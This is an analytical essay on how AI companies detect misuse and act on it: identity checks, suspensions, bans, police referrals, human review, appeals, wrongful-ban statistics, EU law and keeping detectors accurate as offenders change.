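An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither must have a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, such as a redacted test report. Even approved users may not use Claude for extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Anthropic warns them that some requests may still be blocked by mistake.

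Such a check is useful mainly because its result changes the probability of guilt. Suppose the hypothetical company asked all 10,799 flagged users to prove their profession, and 90% of the innocent users but only 20% of the bad actors could do so. The 9,159 users who passed would include 160 bad actors, or 1.7%, which is below the threshold for any further check. Of the 1,640 who failed, 640 would be bad actors, or 39%. That is more than five times the original 7.4% but still too low for a ban, so a failed check should lead to an investigation.

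Checking only a passport would separate the two groups much less well, because most criminals have one. If 80% of bad actors could pass, passing would lower the probability only from 7.4% to 6.6%. An identity check can still deter people who don't want a company to know their name, and it helps investigators connect accounts that belong to the same person.

Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves, because an approved red team's stolen key could give an attacker the tools that Anthropic withholds from everyone else. Anthropic therefore requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace their keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026. Members must also let Anthropic keep their data by default so that it can monitor for misuse.

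Checks burden some innocent people much more than others. A large firm can produce its certificates in an afternoon, while a self-taught researcher may have no credentials to submit. Anthropic also considers factors that have little to do with an applicant's conduct, including the organization's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Some people may lose their accounts after a check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, whose accounts Anthropic suspended after they verified their identity. Nobody has shown that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. If one innocent person in 50 permanently lost an account because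 of a check, the average harm from a check would rise from 1 to 3, and the threshold from 2% to 5.7%.

### Suspensions and bans

A suspension falls between a check and a ban in severity. If the hypothetical company rates the harm of suspending an innocent user for a week at 10, the threshold is 10/60, or 17%, so accounts in the middle band qualify. A suspension also gives investigators time while the suspected misuse is on hold. If nobody investigates during that week, the suspension becomes a ban based on evidence too weak to justify one.

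OpenAI aims to revoke a user's access as soon as it decides that an offense warrants a ban, and it may also ban the person's other accounts. OpenAI says its blocks on individual end users of business customers currently apply to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It cannot reverse these blocks, so its requirement of high confidence fits the cost rule. A company that could correct its mistakes would have a lower B and could act on weaker evidence.

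Banned offenders often return, which makes bans less effective. If half of them opened new accounts unnoticed, the average harm prevented by banning a bad actor would fall from 50 to 25, and the probability needed to justify a ban would rise from 67% to 80%. Getting better at recognizing returning users would make bans more effective and help innocent customers more than simply demanding stronger evidence.

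### Reports to the police

Once a company has reported someone, it no longer controls what happens to that person. OpenAI therefore reports only a small share of its cases. Reviewers first assess the flagged account, and cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not report most of the users it bans for violence.

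The criteria were stricter before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, brought them to public attention. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned it. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. They did not, and on February 10, 2026 the shooter killed eight people. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under its new criteria, which are more flexible because a user may plan violence without mentioning the target, means or timing in a chat. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI also found a second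 account that its system for catching returning users had missed.

A second case came to light in July 2026, again through the *Journal*. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI learned that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), which summarizes the *Journal*'s report. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It replied that most of the queries concerned poisons and that it refers such queries when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

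Critics see these cases as proof that companies should not set their own thresholds for reporting users. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum threshold, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) argued for bringing chatbots under a new law. They stressed that OpenAI's staff had debated making a report before its leadership decided against it. In October 2026, Eby asked for similar duties on social media and other companies after an FBI complaint described long online conversations the shooter had while planning the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint* (2026).

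The cost rule supports part of this criticism. A ban ends someone's access to ChatGPT and the company's view of what they do next, but it does little to stop a shooting. Because a ban prevents so little offline harm, a report may be the only useful response. The requirement that a threat be "imminent" is also harder to defend after a ban than before one, since the company has given up its best way to gather more evidence.

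But the Tumbler Ridge account is widely known because of what happened later. Judging the old criteria would require knowing how many other banned users had sent similar messages and never hurt anybody. Canada's government asked OpenAI to re-examine the messages it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Such a review could show how many more people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria.

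Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's high standard sounded "quite reasonable" and that a lower, mandatory one could harm privacy. He compared it to having Google monitor people's emails and report on them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that much of what people write to chatbots could suggest harm, including messages from people with mental health problems, and that the police often lack the expertise to evaluate it. OpenAI said that overenforcement can distress young people and their families. These objections all concern B, which includes the loss of privacy and the fear and possible danger of a police visit. Geist wants companies to publish their standards, and he accepts that a law may be necessary if they refuse.

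A worked example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose 20 people on the hypothetical platform are planning a killing. Under a strict bar, the company reports ten users, four of whom are planners. Under a looser bar, it reports 200 users, eight of whom are planners. The extra 190 reports include four more planners and 186 innocent people, or about 47 innocent people per planner. Someone willing to accept 50 mistaken reports to prevent one killing would choose the looser bar if the police stopped every planner reported to them. If the police stopped only one in ten, there would be 465 mistaken reports for each killing prevented, and the same person would choose the strict bar.

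The choice therefore depends partly on what the police achieve with the reports, and there is little public evidence on this. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny points out, did not break them down by outcome. It has promised a first report on violence prevention in early 2027. OpenAI made far more reports of child sexual exploitation, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, but these involve a different judgment. Abuse imagery is illegal in itself, whereas a reviewer of violent messages has to predict what somebody will do.

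### When the possible harm is catastrophic

The rule seems to break down when the harm is large enough. Suppose the company sets A at 1,000,000 for a biological attack. The threshold for a ban then falls to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. This is the platform's base rate, so the rule would support banning every user without running a detector. Someone could accept the lower threshold and conclude that, for weapons of mass destruction, any suspicion justifies a ban.

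One mistake in the argument is to multiply the harm the worst offender could do by the probability that an account belongs to any offender. A user who asks about pathogens and means harm would still need the skill and materials to carry out an attack. OpenAI notes that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Suppose a flagged account has a 7.4% chance of belonging to a bad actor, one bad actor in 1,000 would succeed with the model's help, and a successful attack does 1,000,000 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.074 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 74, which is less than the expected harm of 92.6 from a ban.

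This reply is weaker than it looks because its result depends on a guess about how many bad actors would succeed. If one in 100 would, the expected harm is 740 and the ban is clearly worthwhile. Nobody has the data to tell whether the rate is one in 100 or one in 1,000.

The case for a ban depends on what it adds to milder measures. If the company's filters stop 90% of the dangerous answers, the remaining expected harm is 7.4 under the first guess and 74 under the second, so neither supports a ban. But filters can fail. The best evidence of this is the *Journal*'s report that ChatGPT answered some of the users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of harmful content in its difficult test set. At that rate, the expected harm under the second guess would be about 120, enough to support a ban.

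Innocent users' losses can also be larger than in the example. The people whose questions look most like an attacker's include those who develop vaccines and study outbreaks. Banning them carries a small chance of a very large harm, and anyone who counts the unlikely catastrophes that could follow from not banning an attacker has to count this harm too.

OpenAI has argued that it would be unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Its main response was to limit what everyone can get from its models. By default, the models give the general public high-level explanations but withhold the detailed steps a novice would need, and monitors block unsafe answers. OpenAI may later suspend a user and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Life scientists who need more detail can apply for special access.

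Similarly, the hypothetical company could withhold detailed laboratory help from flagged accounts until the users prove their profession. If that did 2 units of harm to an innocent user instead of 100, the average harm to innocent users would be 1.9 per flagged account. The measure would be worthwhile under either guess, even if it prevented only a third of the harm that the filters let through.

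## Reviewing flags, hearing appeals and counting wrongful bans

On the hypothetical platform, the cost rule supports banning the 210 highest-scoring accounts, although about ten belong to innocent people. Reviewers can find some of those ten before the company acts, and appeals can reveal others afterwards. But many wrongly banned people never appeal, so to count wrongful bans, the company also has to re-examine bans that nobody has challenged.

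### Human review before a ban

A careful review of one account could run as follows:

1. The reviewer reads the exchanges that led to the flag, the messages around them and a random sample of the account's other activity, along with the written rule the user may have broken. The software hides the score and the model's reasoning.
2. The reviewer records a decision, the evidence for it and how certain it is.
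3. The software reveals the score and the reasoning. The reviewer may change the decision, but both versions stay on record.
4. Before a permanent ban or a police report, a second reviewer repeats the first two steps without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If they disagree, a senior investigator decides.

AI companies have apparently not published trials of these steps, so the case for them rests on how reviews can go wrong. Reviewers who start from the model's reasoning can share its mistakes, as described earlier, and a very high score may keep them from looking for innocent explanations. Showing reviewers the score can also distort the company's statistics, because the company uses their decisions to estimate how often flags in each score band are correct. If reviewers confirm accounts partly because the scores are high, the top band will look more accurate than it is, and the company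 will trust high scores even more. The company also has to shuffle each day's cases, because a queue sorted by score would reveal which accounts scored highest.

Reviewers still know that every account in the queue was flagged. The company can test how much this affects them by mixing in accounts whose status it already knows, such as verified security testers whose work looks like an attack. If reviewers confirm three of 100 such testers as bad actors, the company can estimate that they wrongly confirm about 3% of the innocent people who are hardest to clear.

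Reviewers also need to see more than the reported item. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who harassed a journalist. The Board is an independent body that judges moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Instagram. When the journalist first complained through Meta employees she knew, Meta removed one insulting post. It identified two posts that showed a bullseye over her face only after her second complaint, and then closed the account. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized Meta's criteria, which included factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity", and warned that different reviewers could reach different outcomes from the same information.

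A second review adds little work because it covers only the accounts that the first reviewers confirmed. In the earlier two-stage example, they confirmed 960 of the 10,799 flagged accounts, and 200 of those belonged to innocent people. If the second reviewers' mistakes were independent of the first reviewers', they would wrongly confirm only about four of the 200. But a security tester's work could mislead both reviewers. If the second reviewers confirmed half of the 200, the company would still ban 100 innocent people. The second reviewers would also clear about 38 of the 760 bad actors, so someone has to settle disagreements.

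Reading more of an account protects innocent users from hasty judgments, but it also invades their privacy. To find 800 bad actors among the flagged accounts, employees would read private conversations of 9,999 innocent people. The company can limit the intrusion by having reviewers record a reason before they open anything beyond the initial material, and by logging who opened which conversation. Software can hide names and contact details that don't bear on the case. Model-written summaries can replace much of the reading, as long as the reviewer checks the original text of anything used as evidence.

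No company could review every ban this carefully. Spending half an hour on each of the 11.4 million bans Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 5,700 full-time reviewers. Software can decide simple matters, such as whether someone signed up from an unsupported country, if a person hears any appeal.

### What companies tell banned users

Many people who lose access to Claude complain that they can't find out why. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's email did not identify the rule Belo had supposedly broken, and that Belo could respond only through an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, by which time the case had drawn wide attention. The ban appears to have been a false positive.

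Also in April, the Hacker News user alpinisme wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that Anthropic had banned about 70 people at an agricultural technology company without warning its account administrators. Each employee received a separate email with a form for a personal appeal. The writer first suspected phishing, then searched their own recent activity for a cause, before learning from colleagues that the whole organization had been banned. Anthropic's help page now describes a separate button for requesting a review when an organization is on hold.

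No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, began with the case of a paying Claude subscriber in California who spent three to four weeks appealing a ban. Anthropic's final reply cited "a violation of our Usage Policy" without saying which part. The campaign wants companies to give clear reasons, warn users where appropriate, offer human review, let banned users export their data and provide a way back. The subscriber's family says it could not retrieve old conversations. Anthropic now states that banned users can log in and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Another banned user, a developer, wrote in *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* that Anthropic refunded €220 but gave no explanation.

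Except in the Belo case, these accounts come only from the people who lost access, and a guilty user could tell the same story. If the notice doesn't describe the conduct, nobody outside Anthropic can tell guilty users from innocent ones, and an innocent user can't rebut the accusation. A security tester could send a client's written permission if the notice mentioned an attack on that client's network, but wouldn't know what to send in reply to "a violation of our Usage Policy".

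AI companies seldom explain publicly why their notices are so vague. The main argument for vagueness is that details help offenders avoid detection next time. That is a good reason to withhold the signals the detector used and the links it found to other accounts, but a weaker reason to withhold the rule, the dates and the general kind of activity, because someone who asked for ransomware already knows what they asked for and when. However, an offender who split an attack into harmless-looking steps would learn from such a notice that the company had connected them. In these cases, the company could describe the activity more generally and show the appeal reviewer the details. Companies probably also avoid detailed notices because checking each explanation costs money and a false written accusation could be used against them in court.

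Anthropic has already become more open about smaller interventions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company promised in June 2026 to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. The Oversight Board's principles for social media companies go further, calling for a notice in a language the user understands that names the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal, and for information on how automation and any government request contributed to the decision.

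### Appeal and restoration

Someone who took no part in the ban should review the appeal, reading the user's explanation as well as the original evidence. The Oversight Board considers an appeal ineffective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. In 2025, a 21-year-old Instagram user in England told the BBC that Meta had rejected his appeal after two minutes (*'There is a problem'*). Two minutes is hardly enough to read a written defense and check it against the evidence, though a quick rejection doesn't prove that software made the decision.

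If an appeal succeeds, the company has to restore the user's account, conversations, files and API keys, refund the subscription for the lost time, and correct anything it told the police or other companies. It should also record which activity the reviewer cleared, so that the detector doesn't flag the user again for the same thing. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright and then reinstated him, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

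The company must also remove the account from its confirmed cases, including those held back for testing, because wrong labels distort both the next detector and its measured recall.

A successful appeal may also show that other bans were wrong. Suppose reviewers banned a user for developing malware because the user had pasted an old computer virus into a conversation for a university course, and the ban was overturned on appeal. The company could then search for other bans with the same recorded reason and reopen them. This would help people who never appealed, and is a strong argument for making reviewers write down specific reasons.

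### A wave of wrongful bans at Meta

A rejected appeal doesn't prove that a ban was right, even if a person reviewed it. In mid-2025, Meta admitted that a "technical error" had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups, but denied having a wider problem. By August, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans on Facebook and Instagram, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A former teacher in London appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Meta restored his account at the end of July and apologized, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

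Meta corrected many of the individual errors after journalists asked about them. It restored a Texas student's account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case, and a Canadian marketer's account the day after. In 2026, the founder of a Juneteenth group, whose accounts hackers had seized, sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the *New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta has apparently not announced a general review of similar bans on people who never reached a reporter.

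In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally. In response, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The review measure did not cover ordinary users.

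Meta argues that more automation will reduce mistakes. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. These figures don't show that fewer innocent people lose their accounts, because "errors" may include missed violations. For example, if human reviewers missed 200 of 1,000 real violations and wrongly punished 100 innocent users, they would make 300 errors. A model that caught 10% more violations would miss 120. If it made 13% fewer errors overall, it would make 261, so it would wrongly punish 141 innocent users, 41% more than the human reviewers did. To rule this out, Meta would have to publish missed violations and wrongful punishments separately.

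### Legal duties in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to give clear and specific reasons when they close an account because of that content, and to disclose any use of automation in the decision. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, so software can't decide them alone. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules.

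Chatbots fit these categories poorly, because most conversations are private and the company's own model writes one side of each. Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be within the law's scope. Its transparency report under the law covers only Claude.ai, not customers who use its models through the API.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). These mainly concern risks to society as a whole and include risk assessments and independent audits. They don't give banned users a new right to complain, because the complaint rules apply to online platforms, not search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026),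 in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions.

European data protection law may help more users contest a ban. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if, for example, this is necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Losing access to a chatbot could be a significant effect for a freelancer whose income depends on it, but may not be for a casual user.

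A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely approves what the software decided. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that Uber had used automated decisions to deactivate several drivers for alleged fraud, because Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part. Recording a reviewer's independent decision before the score appears would provide good evidence that human review was real. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that a user in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic in October 2026. In it, the company wrote that its automated systems had found signs of violations and that its team had reviewed them "to confirm the system's findings". That wording doesn't show whether the team could have reached a different conclusion.

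### What the appeals figures show

Anthropic has published its totals of bans, appeals and overturned bans since the second half of 2024. The percentages in the table are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
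| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's totals include bans for unsupported locations and other breaches of its terms. Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, so they don't measure how well it detects misuse. It may also have changed what it counts. It described its 2024 bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, but since the second half of 2025 it has also listed breaches of its terms and of its policy on supported regions.

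Between late 2025 and early 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold, the number of overturned bans rose 25-fold, and the share of successful appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. A new kind of ban that users can easily disprove, such as one based on a wrong guess about their location, would also raise the share of successful appeals.

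The Anthropic figures for early 2026 can make wrongful bans look very rare or very common. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.37% of all bans. But they are 10.6% of appeals, and if the people who did not appeal were wronged just as often, there were about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. A formula shows what each figure assumes:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

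| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Implied wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 525,000 | 4.6% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The 0.37% figure is right only if every wrongly banned user appeals and wins, and the 10.6% figure only if wrongly banned users always win their appeals but appeal no more often than everyone else. The first is almost certainly too low, since people have many reasons not to appeal. Some take the email for a scam or never see it. Others open a new account, switch to a competitor or assume that nobody will answer. Anthropic's form requires users to log in, which may be impossible for someone whose account was stolen. A person accused of a serious crime may fear drawing more attention, like the former teacher in London who worried that the police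 would come to his door.

The second figure is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But wrongly rejected appeals push the true number up, and the formula also assumes that reviewers never reinstate a guilty user. Nobody outside Anthropic can say where the true number falls between the two figures.

Both measures can be far from the true share of bans that are wrongful. Suppose that, of the hypothetical company's 960 bans, 200 fall on innocent users and 760 on bad actors. If 40 of the innocent users appeal and 30 win, while 38 of the bad actors appeal and one wins, the company overturns 31 bans. That is 3.2% of all bans and 40% of appealed bans, but 21% of all bans are wrongful.

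Appeals are much better at revealing a sudden failure than at measuring the total number of wrongful bans. If successful appeals triple in the week after the company updates a detector, and most of them come from biology teachers, the company knows within days where to look for the problem.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

To measure the rate of wrongful bans, a company can pick bans at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have a new team investigate them from the beginning. Suppose a company re-reviews 1,000 of 11.4 million bans and finds 20 wrongful ones. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, or between 150,000 and 350,000 wrongful bans. If each case took two hours, the review would take one person about a year. Spending half an hour on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 100 times as long and could not produce this estimate.

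The company should mix in accounts that reviewers had cleared, so that the new team can't assume every account it reviews was banned. If the team reviews 1,000 bans, finds 20 wrongful and can't settle another 30, the company should report a rate of between 2% and 5% instead of counting the doubtful bans as correct. A different group should then check the 20, because a team that mistakenly clears even 1% of guilty users would count about ten correct bans as wrongful.

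The company also needs separate samples for different kinds of ban. If 95% of the 11.4 million bans were for unsupported locations or duplicate accounts, a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 bans for misuse. The company would learn little from it about the detectors that look for bad actors.

Account deletions can bias a sample of bans drawn for re-review. Anthropic lets all banned users delete their accounts. If the evidence disappears along with the account, and innocent users delete theirs out of anger more often than other banned users do, the remaining records will make the company look more accurate than it is. The company could avoid this by drawing the sample and re-reviewing it within days of the bans.

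### Unequal error rates

A low overall rate of wrongful bans can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 20,000 innocent security testers use the hypothetical platform, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 1,000. Security testers make up 0.2% of accounts but a tenth of the 9,999 innocent accounts flagged. Reviewers then wrongly confirm 10% of the flagged testers and 1.1% of the other innocent people. The company still bans 200 innocent users in total, but half are security testers. A tester has a one in 200 chance of a wrongful ban, compared with about one in 100,000 for any other innocent user. Using reviewers with security experience would reduce the gap, and so would asking testers for proof of authorization before banning them.

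Language can cause similar differences. The Oversight Board noted complaints about errors in how Meta enforced its policy on dangerous organizations, particularly in languages other than English. Reviewers who rely on machine translation can misunderstand what a user wrote. Wallace reports that during Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. Such a mistake in a conversation about weapons could make an innocent question look like a threat. People who don't read English may also be less likely to appeal if the notice and form are in English, so appeals figures could undercount errors where they are most common.

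Differences between countries are harder to interpret because some follow from a company's rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that a policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, bars people and businesses in unsupported areas from using Claude, along with foreign companies controlled from those areas. A ban on someone living in China is therefore not wrongful in the sense used here, even if the rule is unfair. A ban on a Russian citizen living in a supported country might be wrongful if Anthropic treated the passport as proof of residence. The complaints from Russian passport holders mentioned earlier raise this possibility, and Meduza reports similar ones from Georgia and Armenia, but the cause is still unclear. Some Chinese passport holders passed the same check, so citizenship alone doesn't seem to decide the outcome.

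Complaints can't establish that a company treats one group worse than another. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Showing that Meta wrongly bans these accounts at a higher rate would require knowing how many such accounts there are and how many of the bans were wrong.

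The comparison also depends on the measure. Suppose two countries each have a million innocent users, and the company wrongly bans 20 people in each. It also correctly bans 20 bad actors in the first country and 180 in the second. An innocent person runs the same risk in both countries, but half of the bans in the first are wrongful, compared with a tenth in the second. A company checking for unequal treatment should therefore compare both the risk to innocent users and the share of bans that are wrongful.

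Both comparisons need enough cases from every group. A random sample of 1,000 banned accounts would include only about ten from a language that accounts for 1% of bans, so the company should draw a separate sample for each language it wants to assess. The Oversight Board wants social media companies to publish the number of accounts they close under each rule, in a form that outsiders can break down by region and language. If companies also published the results of re-reviews, outsiders could compare error rates too.

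## Keeping the detector valid as offenders change

A detector can become less accurate over time because offenders change their behavior and stop resembling the old confirmed cases. Retraining often fails to correct this, because most new cases come from the detector's own flags. Tests can also miss the decline. One operation may run thousands of accounts, so 100 confirmed accounts may represent only a handful of independent cases.

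### Offenders who move after a ban

A ban often moves an offender instead of stopping them. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the safeguards got in the way. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model, so anyone counting cases on Fable alone would have thought the abuse had ended.

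*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* distinguishes the gradual changes that fraudsters make from the sudden ones that follow changes to the platform. It calls for methods that can tell them apart, because much of the research ignores the sudden kind. An AI company could check whether a change began on the day of a product launch, but this may not separate the two kinds, because offenders also react to launches. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

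Old cases keep some value because fraudsters occasionally return to old methods. A detector trained only on recent cases could stop recognizing those methods, so a company should at least keep the old cases as a separate test set.

### Learning about new offenders without new cases

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) gives a way to retrain a detector when the old cases no longer represent current offenders. The method uses the old confirmed cases and two pools of unlabeled accounts, one from the old period and one from the new. Offenders may change completely between the two periods, but innocent users must behave the same way in both, and the company must know the base rate of offenders in each.

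Suppose 400 accounts on the hypothetical platform showed a certain pattern of use last quarter, and the old cases suggest that all 400 were innocent. This quarter, 900 accounts show it. If innocent users have not changed, about 500 of the 900 belong to bad actors, although investigators have never confirmed a case with this pattern.

Hammoudeh and Lowd turn this idea into two kinds of estimator. The first works in two steps:

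1. Train an ordinary positive-unlabeled model on the old period, and weight each old unlabeled account by its estimated chance of being innocent. The weighted accounts stand in for innocent users.
2. Train a second model on these accounts and the new pool, treating the new pool as a mixture of innocent users and offenders. One version of this step also uses the old confirmed cases, in case some offenders still behave as before.

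The other estimator skips the intermediate model and applies the subtraction from the earlier training formula twice:

loss on innocent accounts = (loss on old pool − α_old × loss on old cases) / (1 − α_old)

α_new × (loss on new bad accounts) = loss on new pool − (1 − α_new) × (loss on innocent accounts)

In the second line, the loss measures how far the model is from calling every account bad. If an estimate falls below zero, which should be impossible, the researchers use its absolute value instead of zero so that training penalizes the error.

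They compared three versions of their method with the non-negative formula and with an earlier method that allows for some change in the data. The table gives the share of items each method misclassified. "New kinds of positive" means that the old cases covered only some of the digits that counted as positive in the new data.

| Test | Non-negative formula | Earlier method | Hammoudeh and Lowd's versions | Model with true labels for the new data |
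|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no change | 5.5% | 8.6% | 10.0% to 11.6% | 2.8% |
| Digits, some new kinds of positive | 35.1% | 26.8% | 7.1% to 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Digits, only new kinds of positive | 30.9% | 17.1% | 3.1% to 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Spam, 2005 emails to 2007 emails | 40.5% | 34.6% | 25.1% to 28.6% | 0.6% |

The method helped greatly when the positives changed but made results worse when they did not. The spam test is the closest to an AI company's problem because the legitimate email changed too. Much of it came from the energy company Enron in the 2005 collection and from a university server in the 2007 one. The method still beat the others on this test, but it misclassified at least a quarter of the emails, compared with half for guessing.

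On an AI platform, innocent behavior changes with each new model, as customers give it work the previous one couldn't do. If the hypothetical company had released a better coding model between the two quarters, the 500 extra accounts could belong to programmers trying it out. If only one innocent user in 10,000 takes up a new behavior, that adds 1,000 accounts, as many as there are bad actors on the whole platform. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions if both classes can change in any way. When they changed the mix of negatives in some tests, their versions mostly coped with moderate changes, but half the items in those tests were positive, so a change affecting one negative in 10,000 would have made no visible difference.

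The method is also sensitive to errors in the base rates. When Hammoudeh and Lowd made each base rate wrong by 20%, the one-step version's error on digits rose from 9.2% to 25.3% in the worst combination. They suggest estimating the new base rate by running a standard estimator on the stand-in innocent accounts and the new pool. This gives the share of innocent accounts. On the hypothetical platform, an estimate of 99.95% instead of 99.99% would mean 5,000 bad actors instead of 1,000.

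The company could still use the method to decide what to investigate. A pattern that has more than doubled in a quarter deserves some review, and checking 50 of the 900 accounts would show whether half of them are bad or almost none.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that innocent users stay the same. Its method gives old accounts more weight if accounts like them have become more common, and it works for any type of change. But it needs a little labeled information from the new period, such as a few recent confirmed cases, and it assumes the base rates are known. Those cases have to represent current offenders, which is unlikely if the old detector found them.

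### Retraining on the detector's own flags

Investigators confirm most new cases among accounts the detector has flagged. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes the same limit in card fraud, where investigators can check only some of the alerts. The bank learns of fraud in the other transactions only if customers report it, perhaps days later. An AI company seldom gets such reports, because a fraud victim usually doesn't know which AI model the fraudster used.

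Suppose the 1,000 bad actors on the hypothetical platform form two equal groups. The detector catches 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, so it finds 475 and 25 of them, and its recall is 50%. If investigators confirm all 500, 95% of the new cases come from the first group. The company retrains the detector on half of these cases and tests it on the other half. If the new version does as well on each group as the old one did, the measured recall is

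0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 5% = 90.5%

A biased first set of cases can cause the same error, but here the detector creates the bias, and every round of retraining renews it. The new version may also get worse at finding members of the second group because it has so few examples of them.

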